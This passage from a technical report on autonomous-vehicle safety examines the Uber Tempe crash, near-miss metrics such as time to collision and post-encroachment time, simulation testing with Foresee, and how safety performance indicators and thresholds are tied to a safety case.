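For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a "static" prediction is wrong by 1.6 metres after one second, more than a third of the width of a lane on that road. Engineers could compare this error with that of a crude forecast that extends the line through the last two positions. If the crude forecast were repeatedly more accurate just after a change of label, that would point directly to the discarded history as the cause. The calculation needs no outside ground truth, but it misses any object that the sensors never detected.

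The third indicator is how many times per thousand miles the software held back braking, and how each case ended. If the hazard vanished by itself, the case was probably a false alarm. If the operator had to take over, or the emergency was still there after a second, it was probably a near-accident. The total alone would be a poor target, because engineers could reduce it by making the software slower to recognise emergencies. The NTSB reports a similar criticism of California's rule that developers must count disengagements, which are times when the automated system hands over control or the operator takes it.

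Each indicator would also need a threshold, preferably one tied to a specific safety claim. An automatic consistency check could have added another signal, since the radar estimated Herzberg's speed but the lidar had no speed estimate for her 0.4 seconds later.

### Earlier incidents and the internal warning

Uber's crash records, a lagging indicator, contained little evidence of the danger to pedestrians. They listed 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and 8 times from the side. The test car was the striking vehicle in only two. In one it hit a bent bollard, and in the other the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the remaining two, a passer-by damaged a stationary test car.

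Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, warned its top executives that the software was dangerous and the operators poorly trained (Efrati, *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*). According to Fortune (2018), Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Smart Cities Dive reports that he also cited a collision every 15,000 miles and an operator takeover every one to three miles.

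Miller's rate for February is far higher than the average of about two incidents a month in Uber's records. The two figures may cover different kinds of incidents, since the records cover only autonomous mode and Miller blamed operators as well as technology. A takeover every mile or so would still have given Uber plenty of events to study, though many takeovers are harmless.

Miller's email also criticised how the company handled such events. Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* describes a complaint that nobody had properly investigated near misses. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) reported that one car had swerved onto a pavement in Pittsburgh and kept driving there, and that Miller alleged the company "essentially ignored" the episode for days. Uber told the newspaper that a manager had replied to Miller and promised to look into his claims.

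The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* lists tagging near misses on the car's tablet among the duties of Uber's operators. Until autumn 2017, a second employee in the passenger seat did most of this work. Uber then made one person responsible for both driving and tagging, so a near miss could go untagged if that person was looking elsewhere. On the fatal trip, the operator was looking down towards her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Cameras pointed at the operators could have exposed this habit, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

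### What Uber changed and what the NTSB recommended

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. By then it had changed all four design choices. The software kept an object's history when its label changed, could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point along the road, and braked without the delay even when braking could only reduce the severity of the impact. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

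Uber reported that when it ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the fault in this scene, but not that the fix would work for other people and on other streets. Uber also said that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. By then its cars were driving at little more than half their former top speed, so the result may not hold at 45 miles an hour.

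Uber brought back the second employee, added cameras that monitor the driver's attention in real time, and set up a separate safety department. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. Miller had wanted to give everyone on the project the authority to ground the fleet, according to Packt Hub.

The NTSB issued six recommendations. It asked Uber to finish introducing a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. It asked the federal road safety regulator to make developers' voluntary safety reports compulsory and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to allow testing only after experts had reviewed a developer's application, which would have to include a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators. It asked the association of state vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. None of the six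 recommendations would specifically require developers to measure how often their software mispredicts the movements of people near the car.

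## Near misses in simulation: finding and measuring them

Calling an event on a public road a near miss always involves some guesswork, because nobody can replay the event with a small change to see whether it ends in a collision. In a simulator, engineers can do this by restarting the scene a few seconds before the closest approach and changing one detail. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a testing tool that automates this process.

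### How Foresee replays a drive

Foresee starts with a simulated drive in which nothing went wrong. Its first component, the misbehaviour forecaster, checks the recorded movements of the other road users, all scripted, and selects those that came near the test car. In the experiments, "near" meant within 10 metres for vehicles and 50 metres for pedestrians.

The forecaster then checks which road users crossed the test car's path. For the others, Foresee adds small errors to the test car's speed and heading to compute several slightly different paths, and keeps any road user who comes within two metres of one of these paths. Driving software may not behave identically on two runs, so the car might take one of these paths next time. The forecaster then ranks the encounters by risk and marks the moment of closest approach in each as a "risky point".

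A second component cuts a clip of six or ten seconds around each risky point. It puts the other road users back where they were at the start of the clip and lets the driving software drive from there. A third component makes four altered copies of each clip. It either swaps the nearest road user for another model, which may be larger or faster, or gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle. In one example, a slow car reaches the crossing point too late to hit the test car, but the two collide when Foresee substitutes a faster model.

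Because Foresee needs only movement data, it works on black-box systems. Naziri and Stocco tested it in the Carla simulator on InterFuser and Transfuser, two end-to-end systems from the top of Carla's public leaderboard. They ran each system on 120 routes through one simulated town, with hazards such as drivers who run red lights. They then discarded the routes on which the car had already failed, which left 103 for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser.

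The forecaster was compared with three alternatives to test whether it chose good moments to replay. One chose moments at random. Another used SelfOracle, a learned failure predictor that responds to unfamiliar camera images. The third tried every second of every drive, which gives a rough upper limit. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions, with ten-second clips and up to four risky points per drive.

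| How the replayed moments were chosen | InterFuser | Transfuser |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33 | 21 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 |
| Every second | 233 | Not run |

Across both systems, Foresee found 129 per cent more collisions than random choice and 38 per cent more than SelfOracle. Most of that advantage came from InterFuser. On Transfuser, the effect over random choice was very small, and a simpler version that ranked road users only by proximity found more collisions than Foresee (34), though it needed about twice as many risky points. The exhaustive search found more collisions than either, but on InterFuser it found only 3.5 per hour of computing, compared with 14.6 for Foresee.

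Even at the moments Foresee chose, most small changes were harmless. InterFuser collided in about one replay in twelve.

A collision in a replay doesn't prove that the software is defective. Naziri and Stocco describe their changes as conservative, but the random steering angle can be any value the simulator accepts, and no software can avoid every car that swerves into its path. They sort collisions by what the test car hit and from which side, but this doesn't show who was at fault. Li and colleagues also found that autopilots often behave differently when restarted partway through a manoeuvre, so the restart may cause some collisions, rather than the altered vehicle. Replaying each clip unaltered would help to identify these.

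The results for Apollo, a modular system, are easier to interpret. Foresee produced 30 failures in 144 replays. The car hit a fixed object in 21 of them and got stuck in five. When another vehicle intruded into Apollo's lane, the planner produced a sharp path to avoid it. The controller then overcorrected from side to side until the car left its lane and hit a wall, pole or bench. The conflict with the other vehicle was avoidable, but Apollo's planning and control turned it into a crash.

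### Time, distance and braking

Foresee's ranking applies only within a drive. For a general scale of how close a near miss came, *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger* (Hayward, 1972) proposed the time remaining until two vehicles collide. If one vehicle is closing on another at speed Δv across a gap d, the *time to collision* (TTC) is

TTC = d / Δv

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before two vehicles would collide if both kept their speed and course. In *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, Davis, Hourdos and Xiong describe how Hayward plotted TTC over an encounter. It falls as the vehicles approach and rises once somebody brakes or steers away, and Hayward took the lowest value as the measure of danger. Swedish researchers preferred the value when evasive action begins. At urban junctions, they counted a conflict as serious if this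 value was below 1.5 seconds.

TTC leaves out how hard the driver must brake. Suppose one car closes a 20-metre gap at 10 metres per second and another closes a 40-metre gap at 20. Both have a TTC of 2 seconds. The *required deceleration*, if the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, is

a = Δv² / (2d)

which gives 2.5 metres per second squared for the first car and 5 for the second. At equal TTC, doubling the closing speed doubles the braking required. The Swedish researchers ran into this when they moved from urban to rural junctions, and they began to grade conflicts by the ratio of TTC to closing speed.

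*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) also divides the required deceleration by the maximum the car can achieve. If snow limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the first car needs 83 per cent of its available deceleration and the second needs 167 per cent, so the second can't avoid the collision by braking. In Tempe, Uber's car was doing about 43 miles an hour when it was 22 metres from the point of impact. Its required deceleration, by the same formula, was about 8.5 metres per second squared, above the limit of 7 that Uber had set.

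At junctions, TTC often fails altogether. Two vehicles' paths may cross, but a simple prediction that treats each vehicle as a moving point will rarely put both at the crossing at exactly the same instant. The formula then returns infinity, however narrowly they miss each other. *Post-encroachment time* (PET) avoids the prediction. It is the interval between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it:

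PET = t_entry(second) − t_exit(first)

If a cyclist crosses two seconds after a car has passed, the PET is 2 seconds, even if the TTC was infinite throughout. But PET is known only once the second road user arrives. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that it can therefore support monitoring but can't give a warning during the same event. They conclude that no single measure suits every kind of conflict. For crossing and turning traffic, they favour a two-dimensional TTC, which predicts the area each road user will occupy and finds the first overlap. It requires a continuous estimate of each road user's heading and outline, so it depends more on good tracking.

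Naziri and Stocco used Foresee's data to test how well such numbers identify dangerous encounters. They trained a classifier to predict, from the lowest TTC, the distance and the relative speed, which encounters would lead to a failure when altered. It identified 64 to 86 per cent of them in four of the five traffic situations, but only 31 per cent in the fifth, right turns. Between 59 and 88 per cent of its alarms were false. Some failures in right turns came from encounters with a TTC above 30 seconds, too high for any ordinary threshold to flag.

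### Pedestrians and cyclists

Most of these measures come from research on cars, which can't turn on the spot, whereas a pedestrian can stop or change direction within a step. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this difference matters for the related question of which road users a car must detect to stay out of danger, using 1,920 simulated recordings with about 5.5 million labelled objects.

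The new measure uses the area a pedestrian could reach at 2.8 metres per second, shifted slightly forwards because people seldom turn round. It flags a pedestrian as critical if that area overlaps the area the car could reach, or if the pedestrian is on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pedestrians who were critical, recall is the share of critical pedestrians whom the measure flagged, and F1 combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1. RSS, or Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is a set of minimum safe distances devised by Mobileye, a maker of driving systems.

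| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| RSS | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| New pedestrian measure | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

TTC is almost always right when it flags a pedestrian as critical, but it misses 97 per cent of critical pedestrians. The new measure still misses more than half of them. Gamerdinger and colleagues trained classifiers for cyclists and all other road users together, using each object's type, position, size, heading, velocity and visibility. The best, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.35 for RSS. The paper's headline figure is 0.96.

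These scores probably overstate how well the new methods work. No standard definition of "critical" exists, so Gamerdinger and colleagues generated the labels by formula, and one of their two formulas also checks whether a pedestrian's reachable area meets the car's path. The new measure may score well partly because it shares that assumption. They also chose the classifiers' alarm thresholds on the test data, which tends to inflate the result.

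### The Highway Code as a set of checks

Engineers can also check whether a car followed the rules of the road, even if no other road user came close to it. In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) translated parts of the UK Highway Code into *assertions*, logical statements that a computer can test against driving data. They stored vehicle positions and lane shapes in a database and wrote each assertion as a query.

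Rule 163, for example, tells drivers not to get too close to a vehicle they intend to overtake. Harper and colleagues first turn this into a question about something observable: how far apart are the two vehicles when the car begins to cross the centre line? The rule gives no distance, so they chose the car's stopping distance, which they estimate from the Code's own table as

SD = 0.300v + (0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v²)

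with v in miles per hour and SD in metres. The first term is the distance covered while a driver reacts, and the bracket is the braking distance. At 25 miles an hour the total is about 17 metres. They then write the condition as a query, which a person has to compare with the original rule, because software can't confirm that the two mean the same thing.

Rule 162 was harder to translate. Under this rule, drivers should make sure the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" before overtaking. Harper and colleagues modelled the whole manoeuvre for three driving styles to calculate how much clear road each one needs. They then simulated a car overtaking a parked vehicle at 25 miles an hour while another car came towards it at the same speed.

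| Distance to oncoming vehicle at the start | What happened | Relaxed style | Nominal style | Aggressive style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 m | Safe pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 58 m | Near miss, within 1 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 36 m | Head-on collision | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The assertion gives its result as the car starts to pull out, before anything has gone wrong, so it is a leading indicator. But the result depends on the driving style the checker assumes. The simulated car drove in roughly the nominal style, and a checker that assumed an aggressive style would have approved the near miss. An outside observer also often doesn't know which manoeuvre the software has planned.

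Conditions can also change after a manoeuvre starts. Harper and colleagues analysed a video of a human driver who had to abandon overtaking when a car emerged from a dip in the road. Their three assertions about the oncoming car switched from pass to fail as soon as the car became visible, about six seconds in. The assertions briefly switched back to pass in light rain, when the image of the car was small and blurred.

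Under Rule 163, drivers should also glance into the blind spot if necessary before moving out. Harper and colleagues could not write an assertion for this, because a car's position and speed don't show what it perceived. TTC, PET and required deceleration have the same limit, since all three can be identical for a car that detects a pedestrian and correctly keeps its speed and for one that fails to detect the pedestrian and avoids a collision by chance. Even a change of speed is only weak evidence that the car detected somebody, because cars also change speed for other reasons, as Uber's car in Tempe did when it slowed for a turn.

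### Do near misses predict crashes?

Near misses, like any leading indicator, are useful only if they are related to crashes. Many researchers assume a relationship known as Heinrich's triangle. Heinrich, who wrote about industrial accidents, conjectured that minor events outnumber serious ones in stable proportions. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which tests hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on stretches of road, cites two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes. The two kinds of event should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated.

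Some evidence supports both conditions. The 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary Americans' driving, captured 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. An analysis published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found a strong relationship between how often contributing factors appeared in crashes and in near-crashes. A later analysis, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, concluded that near-crashes can inform models of high- and moderate-severity events.

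Davis and colleagues cite broad surveys in which the number of crashes at fixed locations sometimes rose with the number of conflicts, sometimes fell, and sometimes showed no relationship to it. The expected number of crashes is the number of conflicts multiplied by the share that end in a crash, so one explanation is that this share varies. Early Swedish work put it at around one in 100,000 for serious conflicts. In Davis and colleagues' causal model, the share depends on how well people take evasive action, so a figure measured with human drivers may not hold for driving software, and a figure measured with one version of the software may not hold for the next.

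Near-miss counts can be misleading. In the pedestrian test, System A's lucky passes fell from 80 to 20 per 1,000 runs when it moved from the wide street to the narrow one. An analyst who counted each lucky pass as a near miss would report a 75 per cent improvement, even though collisions had quadrupled.

Knipling and af Wählberg (2019) object that the causes differ too much. They argue that because crashes vary by type and severity, a mixed collection of hard braking, swerves and lane drifts can't represent serious crashes. The 100-Car data give this objection some support, since drivers reacted in 95 per cent of near-crashes but only 66 per cent of crashes. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* found a severe discrepancy in the same data for rear-striking events, in which the study car hits or nearly hits the vehicle ahead.

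The reactions differ partly because the 100-Car study defined a near-crash as an event that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre. Such collections are therefore a poor guide to undetected hazards. If an automated car passes a pedestrian it never detected, it doesn't brake or swerve, so a search for hard braking will not find the event.

Extreme value methods offer a way to estimate crash risk without assuming a fixed ratio. An analyst takes the worst value in each period, such as the shortest PET in each hour at a junction, fits a curve to these values and extends it to zero, where the gap disappears and the vehicles collide. If z is the shortest PET with its sign reversed, the usual curve for the probability that an hour's worst value is no worse than z is

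G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

μ sets the typical hourly worst value, σ the spread, and ξ how quickly the most extreme values become rare. The chance of a collision in any hour is 1 − G(0).

This chance is very sensitive to ξ. With invented values of μ = −2 seconds and σ = 0.4 seconds, a ξ close to zero implies a collision about every 150 hours, and a ξ of −0.1 implies one about every 1,000 hours. If ξ is −0.2, collisions are impossible. An estimate of ξ from a few dozen hours of data can easily be wrong by that much. Davis and colleagues report that the first attempt to apply the method to driving, in 1996, produced a crash probability of zero for all three measures it used.

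Later attempts have done better. A 2006 study of PET that adjusted for traffic flow predicted crash frequencies consistent with recorded frequencies at some junctions. Salah and colleagues describe recent work that applies the method to two-dimensional TTC, calculated from autonomous vehicles' sensor data on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) extends this to near misses with kerbs and barriers.

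The method only partly answers Knipling and af Wählberg, because it still assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces the recorded values. Davis and colleagues point out that if ordinary driving and close calls follow different distributions, a curve fitted to ordinary driving will generally not give the crash probability. A software defect can create this situation, since thousands of encounters with pedestrians whom a car tracks correctly reveal little about what happens when it loses track of one. The method is more convincing if analysts can fit separate curves to encounters with tracked and untracked pedestrians, which requires knowing which pedestrians the software tracked.

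### Mistaking a near miss for a success

An organisation that records its near misses may still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, people assessed a manager whose space mission had escaped failure only by luck. They rated this manager much more favourably than one who had made the same decisions and been unlucky. In another, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than people who didn't.

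In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that people became more cautious when a near miss was described as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it was described as a disaster that somebody had avoided. A test log that records only "no collision" makes the second interpretation more likely. Naziri and Stocco also warn that overlooking near misses can make a driving system seem safer than it is. Foresee's replays may help because they show engineers the collision that a slightly faster car would have caused.

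## Choosing indicators for a pedestrian crossing from a safety case

As a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, engineers can record missed detections, prediction errors, time to collision and dozens of other quantities. One way to decide which of these matter, and which values are cause for concern, is to start from the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is small enough to test. Engineers then look for measurements that would show one of those claims to be false.

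*Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) gives a short example that suits a crossing. The main claim, that the vehicle avoids pedestrians, rests on three sub-claims: the vehicle detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around the ones it has detected, and stops if it can't manoeuvre. Developers support each sub-claim with tests, analysis or simulation.

The three sub-claims in this short version leave out prediction, which failed in the Tempe crash. Uber's software detected Herzberg but predicted the wrong path for her. Engineers who measured only those three sub-claims would have learned that the car failed to manoeuvre, but not why. A safety case for a crossing needs a fourth sub-claim, that the software correctly predicts where detected pedestrians will walk.

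### From a claim to a threshold

A *safety performance indicator* (SPI) ties a measurement to a claim. The term has long been used in aviation, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, applies it to driving. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, found the standard's original wording too loose and proposed a stricter definition, in which an SPI consists of a metric and a threshold. The metric's values must be measured, and comparing them with the threshold must bear on a claim in the safety case. If the metric fails the comparison, which they call an SPI violation, the claim is false.

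A metric with no claim attached is not an SPI. Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners. Passengers care about this, so it is a useful key performance indicator, but it may have nothing to do with how often the car crashes. A developer who thinks rough cornering indicates dangerous control would have to add that claim to the safety case before using the metric as an SPI.

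A metric with no threshold isn't an SPI either. If a camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians, nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the car is safe enough. Suppose the developer will accept one collision per 100 million kilometres, and once every 100 kilometres the car meets a pedestrian it would hit if it failed to detect them. Over 100 million kilometres, the camera misses 10,000 of these million pedestrians, and the other sensors can miss no more than one of those 10,000. On a route with a tenth as many pedestrians, they can miss one in 1,000, so the same camera could be good enough there but not on the first route.

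The table applies the definition to the pedestrian crossing. The detection threshold comes from *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023), the collision budget from Koopman and Kane, and the idea of counting buffer-zone violations from Koopman. The other metrics and thresholds are illustrative.

| Claim | Metric | Violation | Where engineers read it |
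|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle avoids pedestrians | Collisions per 100 million km | Clearly more than one | Incident reports |
| It detects them | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in tests | Object list and an independent record |
| It predicts their paths | Share of pedestrians more than 1 m from their predicted position after one second | More than twice the share in tests | Predictions and later object lists |
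| It leaves them enough room | Buffer-zone violations per 10,000 crossings | More than one | Positions of car and pedestrian |
| It stops if there is no room | Stops that use over 90% of the available braking, per 10,000 crossings | More than five | Speed and deceleration |

In a modular system, engineers have an observability point for every row, but with a single network like PilotNet they have none for the detection and prediction rows, which would usually give the earliest warning.

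Under UL 4600, developers choose their own thresholds, and a lax one satisfies the definition of an SPI as well as a strict one. Underwriters Laboratories, which developed the standard, states that it defines no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), however, the standard rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the harm predicted from leading indicators with the harm that followed, and recalibrating those indicators.

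Ratiu and colleagues also point out that a claim can be false even when its SPI holds, although a violated SPI does mean that the claim is false. System A, which failed to detect one pedestrian in ten, could have met a collision threshold on the wide street for a long time. They propose "meta-SPIs" to catch such gaps. One is triggered when an SPI high up in the safety case is violated while every SPI below it holds. If cars keep entering pedestrians' buffer zones although the detection and prediction figures look normal, the safety case probably lacks a sub-claim or an indicator. Ratiu and colleagues have yet to validate the idea in practice.

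### One incident in fifty million kilometres

An SPI tests the safety case, which is a different purpose from that of an on-board monitor. Autoware's emergency braking, for example, has a fraction of a second to determine whether one car must brake for one pedestrian, and the record of other cars is irrelevant. Koopman and Kane note that an SPI violation may sometimes also shut a vehicle down, but that there is often nothing for the individual vehicle to do, and that some violations appear only in a later review of the whole fleet's data. The same event can serve both purposes, since emergency braking protects the pedestrian and engineers later count how often the fleet needed it.

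Koopman and Kane illustrate this with a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. When such an incident happens, it may be the one that the budget allows or part of a worrying trend. Suppose the fleet has driven 50 million kilometres. At the budgeted rate, engineers should expect 0.5 incidents. If incidents occur independently, the probability of exactly k of them is

P(k) = e^(−0.5) · 0.5^k / k!

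and the probability of three or more is

1 − e^(−0.5) · (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) ≈ 0.014

The table extends the calculation to fleets that are more dangerous than the budget allows.

| Incidents in 50 million km | Chance at the budgeted rate | Chance at three times the rate | Chance at ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| Two or more | 9% | 44% | 96% |
| Three or more | 1.4% | 19% | 88% |

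One incident is therefore weak evidence against the safety case, but three would be hard to explain by chance. With a threshold of three, however, a fleet with three times its budgeted incident rate would not trigger a violation about four times out of five over this distance, so the absence of an SPI violation is only weak evidence that the fleet is within its budget.

The 1.4 per cent chance of a false alarm is also for one indicator checked once. If a safety case has 20 such independent indicators, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is about 25 per cent. Software updates also leave less data for each version. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 requires developers to record which vehicle configuration each SPI reading belongs to. If the 50 million kilometres are split equally among five software versions, each version has only 10 million kilometres and an expected 0.1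 incidents.

One practical reason to prefer leading indicators, where they exist, is that they generate much larger datasets, as the British transport research organisation TRL notes. A fleet may pass thousands of pedestrians safely for every one it hits. TRL also advises against judging automated vehicles by a single measure based on traffic safety statistics.

### Searching the argument for weak points

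The crossing table could have many more rows. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose a systematic way to find them, rather than the usual reliance on engineering judgement or whatever data are available. Before the vehicle goes into service, engineers go through each element of the safety case and ask what could happen on the road to defeat it. They record each answer as a challenge, along with the evidence that would make the challenge valid. For each piece of evidence, they define what to monitor, how to judge it and what value should trigger a response.

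The example concerns the component that detects objects. One claim is that the test platform represents the real vehicle. A new camera or processor could make this untrue, so any notice of a change to the vehicle triggers a review. Another claim is that the test cases cover the conditions in which the vehicle drives. To check this, the monitor compares light levels, surfaces and colours in the camera images with those in the test set. Other triggers are an unapproved software version and a camera that hasn't been calibrated for more than six months. Each of these could invalidate the evidence that the car detects pedestrians, even though none involves counting them.

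Each monitor traces back to a claim, so engineers can explain why it is there. But the method depends on somebody thinking of the challenge. Designers who never suspect that a network relies on shirt colour, for example, will not write a challenge about clothing.

The indicator for the detection claim triggers when the rate of missed pedestrians is more than 10 per cent above the rate in tests. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy chose this threshold because the component in their example comfortably exceeded the safety requirement in testing. A 10 per cent rise would still satisfy the requirement but suggest that something has changed.

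With such a small margin, the rate of false alarms depends heavily on the length of the counting period. Suppose the tests predict ten misses per 1,000 miles. If engineers check after every 1,000 miles, chance alone will produce 12 or more misses and set off the trigger about 30 per cent of the time. To bring false alarms down to 5 per cent, they need to count over about 27,000 miles, with about 270 expected misses. A large fleet covers that distance quickly, but engineers who want separate figures for one junction or one kind of weather will wait much longer.

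When the trigger is crossed for good reason, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask for an assessment of its impact. The detector may be worse than the developer thought, the surroundings may have changed, the problem may affect cars in only one region, or the trigger may have been a poor choice. Engineers can also rebut the evidence, perhaps by showing that a different type of sensor still detects the pedestrians in question, and record that reasoning in the safety case. Otherwise they have to act, for example by lowering the vehicles' speed, keeping them out of certain conditions or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

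This is more lenient than Koopman and Kane's definition, in which a violation alone disproves the claim. The leniency is reasonable when a threshold can be crossed by chance, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure explain violations away. The quality of the rebuttals therefore matters as much as the choice of triggers.

### What each module has to expose

A missed-detection rate is useful only if somebody can count the misses, which is hard on a public road without ground truth. The German research project autotech.agil faced this problem. It brought together about 40 institutions to develop four automated prototypes for city traffic, including a taxi, a shuttle and a cargo vehicle. The prototypes were meant to assess their own performance while driving and adapt when it fell.

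Their software consists of separate services that exchange messages. Engineers can read a quantity inside a service only if somebody has designed an interface for it, and adding one late may mean changing software, computers or sensors. The partners often did not know what information they needed to give one another. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes the process the project developed in response.

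The process has four roles. Safety engineers know which hazards matter. Function experts build the individual functions and know how they fail, while system architects know how the parts of the system connect. Coordinators bring these people together and keep the records. All of them start from a description of the system, its intended uses and a preliminary architecture.

One approach derives indicators from the top down. At a crossing, the vehicle must detect pedestrians reliably because a missed detection could lead to a collision. The safety engineers therefore ask for the probability of a missed detection while the car is driving. The function experts reply that nobody can measure this directly, so they suggest proxies. These are the perception model's uncertainty and three conditions that affect how well the model detects objects: the time of day, the weather and the vehicle's speed.

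In the other, bottom-up line of work, the function experts list the ways in which the perception function could degrade or fail. Direct sunlight can overexpose the image, dirt or a plastic bag can cover part of the lens, and the hardware can overheat. The experts propose a flag that shows whether the function is impaired, and a temperature reading. If the whole processing unit fails, it can't report anything, so a separate computer has to monitor a regular "heartbeat" signal from the unit and detect when it stops.

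The two approaches find different indicators. A safety engineer who starts from the collision might never think of temperature, while a camera expert who starts from the hardware might never ask how likely the system is to miss someone on a crossing.

The coordinators collect all proposals in a log. Each entry needs at least a description, a range of possible values and a unit, and preferably a note of how uncertain the reading is. The coordinators merge duplicates and send vague entries back. The architects then try to define an interface for each remaining indicator. They decide which service provides it, in what data format and how often, and check whether the hardware has enough bandwidth. If they can't build the interface, the vehicle won't have that reading, and the group must look for a substitute.

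Schubert and colleagues report that function experts often saw supplying the indicators as an extra burden, and that it helped to explain who needed the information and why. The partners had also underestimated how hard it would be for newcomers to understand the architecture, which the prototypes had inherited from an earlier project. A simple web-based tool for documenting interfaces made the architecture easier to understand. But the tool couldn't formally link each interface to the requirement behind it, so the project did not achieve full traceability.

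The process also leaves thresholds out of its scope, so it produces metrics and the means to read them, but no SPIs as Koopman and Kane define them. The project held separate workshops on how a vehicle should adapt when an indicator worsens, and found no simple way to make that part of the process. Monitoring across a fleet remains future work. The evidence that the process helps comes from the participants' own experience, and they did not compare the vehicles' safety with and without the indicators.

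### Standing in for a missed detection

The proxies at the crossing differ in what they require from the software. To estimate uncertainty with an *ensemble*, engineers train several networks for the same task and measure how far they disagree. With *dropout*, they run one network several times, switching off random parts each time, and measure how much the answer changes. Dropout needs access to the inside of the network, so it suits a grey-box component. Both methods can miss an error when the answers agree. For example, every network in the ensemble may confidently overlook a pedestrian in dark clothing, which leaves no disagreement to measure. Engineers therefore have to test separately whether the uncertainty rises when the detector fails.

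Weather, time of day and speed come from outside the network, so engineers can record them even when the network is a black box. They indicate how well the detector does on average in those conditions, but nothing about a particular pedestrian. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show in *CUBICS* how much this average can differ between conditions. They ran an object detector on labelled driving images from a public dataset and counted how many of the people in the images it found.

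| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure fits a clear day well but is badly wrong for fog. The fog estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 22 people. The calculation adds one imaginary success and one failure to each row, which gives (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 25 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 44 per cent. Herd and colleagues conclude that fog at dawn or dusk needs more testing, or that the vehicle should not drive in those conditions yet. The counts treat everybody in the images alike, so they don't show how often the detector misses people who are about to step in front of the car.

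These differences also mean that a foggy month can push the fleet's rate of missed detections past the 10 per cent trigger even though the software hasn't changed, while a run of clear days can hide a real decline in detection. Keeping a separate count and threshold for each set of conditions is safer, but it leaves less data for each.

The car also has to recognise the conditions correctly. If it is 80 per cent sure it is raining, Herd and colleagues assign 0.8 of each result to rain and 0.2 to dry weather. They also tested what happens when results from clear days end up in the wrong category. The estimate for fog soon became too optimistic because there were so few real fog results to outweigh the misclassified ones.

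Any such proxy depends on an earlier comparison with labelled data. A table of detection rates by weather applies to only one version of the detector, so a developer who retrains the network has to redo the table.

### The safety case as a prior belief

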